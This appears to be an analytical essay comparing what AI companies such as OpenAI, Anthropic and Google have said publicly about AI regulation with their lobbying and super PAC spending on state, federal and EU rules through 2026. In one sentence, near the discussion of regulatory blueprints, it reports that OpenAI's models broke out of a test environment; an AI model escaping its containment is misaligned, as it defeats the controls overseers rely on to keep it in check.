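Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, donated $1 million of his own money to Public First, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Public First is a network that wants stronger safeguards and opposes Leading the Future. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company separately gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that none of it went to elections. *What All the AI Spending in This Ohio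 District Race Is Really About* (Houghtaling, 2026) is therefore imprecise when it describes super PACs as "backed by AI giant Anthropic". But the condition may matter less than it seems, because a gift that covers a network's other costs can free up other donors' money for campaigns.

The choice of targets is more informative than the total spending. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary in New York, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future evidently wanted to make an example of a legislator who had regulated AI developers. Its later spending is harder to interpret because most of it went to safe seats.

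AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional races in the 2026 elections, but that total includes both networks, so it is a poor measure of opposition to regulation. The money can also be hard to follow through official filings. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports Sledge's finding that Leading the Future routed over $30 million through new Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working. He was judging the tactic, and his remark doesn't show that OpenAI had changed its position on preemption.

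### What lobbying totals measure

Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reports that federal AI lobbying spending totaled roughly $130 million in 2025, including $37.2 million in the fourth quarter, up 38% from a year earlier. Microsoft, Meta and Google led the spending.

These totals show how much companies care about federal policy and how quickly their interest is growing, but not what they are asking for. OpenAI and Anthropic had some of the largest increases in 2025, when they took opposite sides on preemption. A company may also be lobbying about data centres, government contracts or export controls. OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Data Center Coalition, a trade group that hired lobbyists to approach the White House about data centres.

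The counts are also rough. Tanglis and O'Grady searched lobbying disclosures for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "data centers". They warn that this search misses lobbyists who describe the same work in other terms, such as "energy infrastructure". It also counts people who spend most of their time on other issues. By their count, Intuit, best known for tax software, had 51 AI lobbyists in 2025, six more than Google.

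## Comparing what companies said about regulation with what they lobbied for

A company that praises regulation and then fights a bill can fairly be said to contradict itself only if the praise and the bill concern the same kind of rule, at the same level of government, at around the same time. A rule might require a developer to get a licence to build or release a model, submit to outside audits, report to the government, or pay for the harm it causes, and a company can sincerely want one of these and reject another. The level of government matters because a call for federal law isn't a promise to support a state's. The date matters because companies sometimes change their minds for good reasons.

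This is a lenient test, and it is easiest on vague companies. One that has only ever asked for "smart regulation" can't fail it.

### OpenAI's 2023 proposals and the bills that followed

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made specific proposals for regulation at a Senate hearing in May 2023. When a senator asked which reforms he would make if it were up to him, Altman proposed a new agency that would license AI efforts above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. He also wanted safety standards, including specific tests that a model had to pass before release, and independent audits to check compliance. In its comments to the NTIA, OpenAI supported licensing too, but for future models likely to be more capable than any already shown to be safe. Altman said in an interview that year that he didn't think AI companies should have "full immunity" from liability.

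SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed in August 2024, included some of what Altman had recommended, such as annual outside audits, though it didn't require a licence. But it was a state bill and he had been describing federal and international rules, so the two aren't directly comparable. The episode still reflects poorly on OpenAI, which asked for no amendments and so made no effort to save the audits. Senator Wiener replied to the company, according to Longterm Wiki's summary, that California shouldn't wait for Congress and that the bill only formalised safety evaluations the labs had already promised to perform.

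The clearest mismatch came in Illinois, after Stein-Perlman had stopped updating his record. In April 2026 OpenAI backed SB 3444, which would shield frontier developers from liability for killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, or for causing over $1 billion in property damage, unless they acted intentionally or recklessly. In return, developers would have to publish a safety plan, but the bill gave nobody the means to enforce it. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, quoted the law professor Gabriel Weil calling this approach "pretty indefensible". Anthropic opposed the bill.

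A month later OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor". According to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, the company said it had backed the bill for other reasons and had been silent on that provision. This is hard to accept, because the bill's sponsor had described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI", and in April a company spokesperson had defended its approach to reporters. These statements can be compared directly because they concern the same state bill and date from the same period.

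At the same time, OpenAI endorsed a much stronger Illinois bill, SB 315, which Anthropic also supported. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. From 2028, large developers must undergo annual independent audits, which neither California nor New York requires (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). SB 315 appeared to be the first state bill in which OpenAI had endorsed third-party audits, according to Transformer.

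The Illinois measure OpenAI endorsed includes part of what Altman asked for in 2023. The auditors he described would have measured models against safety standards set for the whole industry. Auditors in Illinois will check whether a company has followed its own framework, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), so a developer with modest commitments could pass. OpenAI's support for outside scrutiny also varies by state. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that in Massachusetts, OpenAI endorsed a bill that lacked two provisions in the version Anthropic had endorsed: independent testing every six months and the power for the attorney general to sue.

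Google's lobbying has matched its public statements more closely than OpenAI's has, because Google asked for less regulation in the first place. In 2023 it told the NTIA that it did not want a new AI regulator. It preferred a "hub-and-spoke" model, in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, would advise the existing regulators of finance, health care and other sectors. It also wanted the businesses that deploy AI to assess the risks of their own uses. Its opposition to SB 1047, which would have put duties on developers, was consistent with those positions.

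### Lobbying on the EU AI Act

Stein-Perlman's clearest example of companies supporting regulation in public while lobbying against it in private is the EU's AI Act. In 2023 the European Parliament moved to regulate foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Developers would have had to show that they had reduced risks to fundamental rights, checked their training data for bias and limited their environmental impact. Bram Vranken of the watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* that technology companies were calling for AI regulation in public while fiercely resisting any rules on foundation models in private.

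Vranken's figures show how much access the industry had, but not what anyone asked for. Corporate interests accounted for 66% of the meetings on AI that members of the Parliament held in 2023, up from 56% over the previous four years, and industry accounted for 86% of those held by senior Commission officials. Google's chief executive met three commissioners in one day.

For that, the better evidence is the Future of Life Institute's company-by-company account, which draws on reporting by *Time*, *Politico* and *The Verge*:

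- OpenAI argued that models like GPT-4 should not face strict obligations unless someone adapted them for a specific use. It also pushed to delay transparency requirements and to limit liability for general-purpose models.
- Google lobbied against classifying general-purpose models as "high-risk" and wanted the rules to apply further down the value chain.
- Meta opposed strict obligations and sought exemptions for open-source models.

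The Institute found nothing on Anthropic or xAI. Stein-Perlman also names Microsoft, but Vranken's article has little about the company beyond its chief executive's trips to meet European policymakers.

Some of these cases are more damning than others. Google asked for roughly the same things in Brussels as it had in Washington. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, attacked the EU's approach on social media, so Meta was open about its view. Two European start-ups, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, pressed the French and German governments to resist the rules, and Mistral's head of EU relations, a former French minister, helped start an open letter against the Act.

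OpenAI is the company whose lobbying appears to conflict with its public statements. It can partly defend itself, because Altman proposed licensing for models more powerful than GPT-4, and a company can want strict rules for those and light ones for GPT-4. That doesn't explain its push to delay transparency requirements. In 2023 Altman was saying that he wanted governments to have, immediately, "much more insight into what companies like ours are doing". He was not talking about EU law in particular, so his statement and the lobbying don't directly contradict each other, but they come close.

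Stein-Perlman came to a similar view in his 2024 exchange with a reader. He first replied that a lab might support a law in public and quietly work to fix its flaws, but then concluded that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Meta had lobbied especially against the rules for foundation models, and that this was inconsistent with what OpenAI and Altman had said in public.

His first reply is still useful because it distinguishes repairing a law from weakening it. Exempting foundation models from the strict rules doesn't count as a repair. For someone worried about extreme risks, those rules were the most important part of the Act.

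### Favouring regulation but opposing the bill

The companies' best reply is that a company can support regulation and still oppose a bill that is badly written or comes from the wrong level of government. Lehane (2026) made the second argument at length in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. He repeated OpenAI's warning about a patchwork of state laws, which he said would divert developers' resources from safety. He also made the strong argument that states lack the expertise and the access to classified systems needed to judge national security risks.

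A company that sincerely objects only to a bill's flaws can propose amendments, as Anthropic did on SB 1047 and OpenAI did not. It should also be more willing to support a bill without those flaws. SB 1047 would have made companies liable for catastrophic harm, whereas SB 53 focused on transparency, yet Transformer found companies "quietly pushing back" against the weaker bill too. OpenAI did not support SB 53 until after Newsom had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

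OpenAI has largely dropped the objection to state laws. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (May 2026), Lehane described a plan he calls "reverse federalism", in which OpenAI would persuade a group of large states to pass matching laws that together would amount to a national standard. His model was data privacy, where industry lobbyists had secured near-identical laws in many states while Congress passed nothing. Privacy advocates widely saw those laws as giveaways to industry, particularly because they didn't let people sue.

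Lehane made a practical argument that Congress was deadlocked and the big Democratic states were going to regulate anyway, so the only question was "what kind" of regulation they would choose. But Congress wasn't close to acting in 2024 either, when OpenAI told California to leave frontier AI to the federal government. OpenAI most likely cared at least as much about what SB 1047 required as about whether a state or the federal government imposed it. That is a legitimate reason to oppose a bill, but it wasn't the main reason the company gave.

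### Do all the companies oppose strong regulation?

Stein-Perlman wrote in September 2025 that every US frontier AI company opposed strong regulation to some degree. This was a fair description of 2025, but not of 2023, when chief executives including Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the Senate for strong rules. Amodei testified that new models should have to pass rigorous safety tests before release. He accepted that this might slow AI development substantially and that the slowdown might be necessary.

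Anthropic then asked for much less. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that the company settled on transparency laws because nobody knew what form the risks would take and little else seemed politically possible. That is plausible, but he doesn't mention that he had asked for mandatory testing in 2023. He also credits Anthropic with helping to pass the RAISE Act. Jack Clark had criticised that bill in 2025, so Anthropic may have come to support only the milder version that Governor Hochul signed. OpenAI also gave a favourable account of its own record in April 2026, when it cited its collaboration with California lawmakers on safety legislation without dwelling on its earlier resistance. Dated letters are better evidence of a company's past position than its later accounts.

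In the summer of 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. All three wanted outsiders to test the most capable models before release, as The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reported. They differed on how much power the government should have.

| Company | Model for the regulator | Who would test models | Power to stop a release |
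|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Federal Aviation Administration | A government agency or authorised private evaluators | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator | An industry-funded body that the government oversees | Reviews would be voluntary at first |
| OpenAI | The International Atomic Energy Agency, for an international forum | The federal government | Not for the evaluator in its June blueprint |

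The entry on OpenAI's blueprint comes from the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), which noted that most of what the scheme needed to work had yet to be built. By August, after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment, the company had gone further, and Lehane said he wanted a national law with mandatory safety standards and a mechanism for pausing development.

Anthropic's plan is strong regulation. The detailed version, which Anthropic (2026) published alongside Amodei's essay, covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. It would let an agency fine a developer, forbid it from deploying more models, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use. The plan is softer in places than the essay. Anthropic presents the power to block models as a range of options and says policymakers could begin with a lighter version. Even so, Stein-Perlman's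 claim no longer describes what Anthropic says it wants. The claim may still hold for Meta and xAI, neither of which had published a comparable plan when the other three did, although Elon Musk called Google DeepMind's plan "a good starting point".

Companies can support a general plan more easily than a specific bill, and legislators have begun to introduce bills. The FRONTIER Act in Congress would let the government suspend a model's development or deployment if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. Shortly before its sponsors introduced it, Lehane wrote that many provisions of their draft were "worthy of support", which is positive but falls short of an endorsement. If a company lobbies to remove the suspension power, that will be stronger evidence of its position than its essays.

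### The charge of regulatory capture

Some critics think the companies want strong rules to protect themselves from competition. Economists call this regulatory capture. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have lawyers, security teams and Washington contacts that start-ups lack, and these would help them get through a demanding certification process.

David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has made this charge over open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In a dispute with Amodei that Fortune (2026) covered in August, he also called the idea of a regulator "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in long lines for approval while China went ahead. His two objections are hard to reconcile, since the longest queues would hold up the companies that are supposed to benefit.

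The simplest form of the charge doesn't fit Anthropic's plan. The plan's rules would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Few start-ups would meet those thresholds. The charge is stronger when the competitor is a large company that releases open weights. A developer can withdraw a closed model if a regulator orders it to, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, so a rule allowing such orders would burden an open-weight competitor much more.

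In July 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and more than 200 other companies signed an open letter defending open weights. Anthropic didn't sign, but said it had never advocated a ban (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Many of the signatories had a commercial interest in the outcome.

SB 3444 is a better example of a rule that would have served the largest developers, because it offered them protection from lawsuits and required very little in return. Under Anthropic's plan, by contrast, complying with the federal rules would give a company no immunity under state law. Companies' motives don't determine whether Stein-Perlman was right about strong regulation, because a company that wants strict rules for selfish reasons still wants them.

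### Are companies more hostile in private?

OpenAI's conduct in Brussels fits Stein-Perlman's impression that companies oppose regulation more in private than in public, and so does some American evidence. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Politico that OpenAI had consistently worked to weaken both California bills and had pressed Hochul to bring the RAISE Act closer to California's law. Calvin is an opponent of OpenAI, which had subpoenaed him over his work on SB 53. But Lehane himself said he and his colleagues had been particularly successful in shaping the two states' laws through their governors' offices. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one stakeholder had engineered the governor's decisions.

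Calvin also gave evidence on the other side. He had expected OpenAI to push Illinois to drop the audits and was pleasantly surprised when it endorsed them, which suggests that its private lobbying there was no harsher than its public position. Much of the industry's hostility to regulation has also been open. For example, Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in public letters.

The pressure to sound supportive of regulation has grown since Stein-Perlman wrote. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, which advocates for AI regulation, argues that public fear of AI has made it untenable for technology executives to oppose every rule, so each is trying to get "in the driver's seat" instead. If she is right, companies now have more reason to keep their objections private than they did in 2025. The known cases can't establish how often companies' private lobbying differs from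 their public statements, because private lobbying mostly comes to light when it embarrasses someone, and cases where the two match tend to go unreported.
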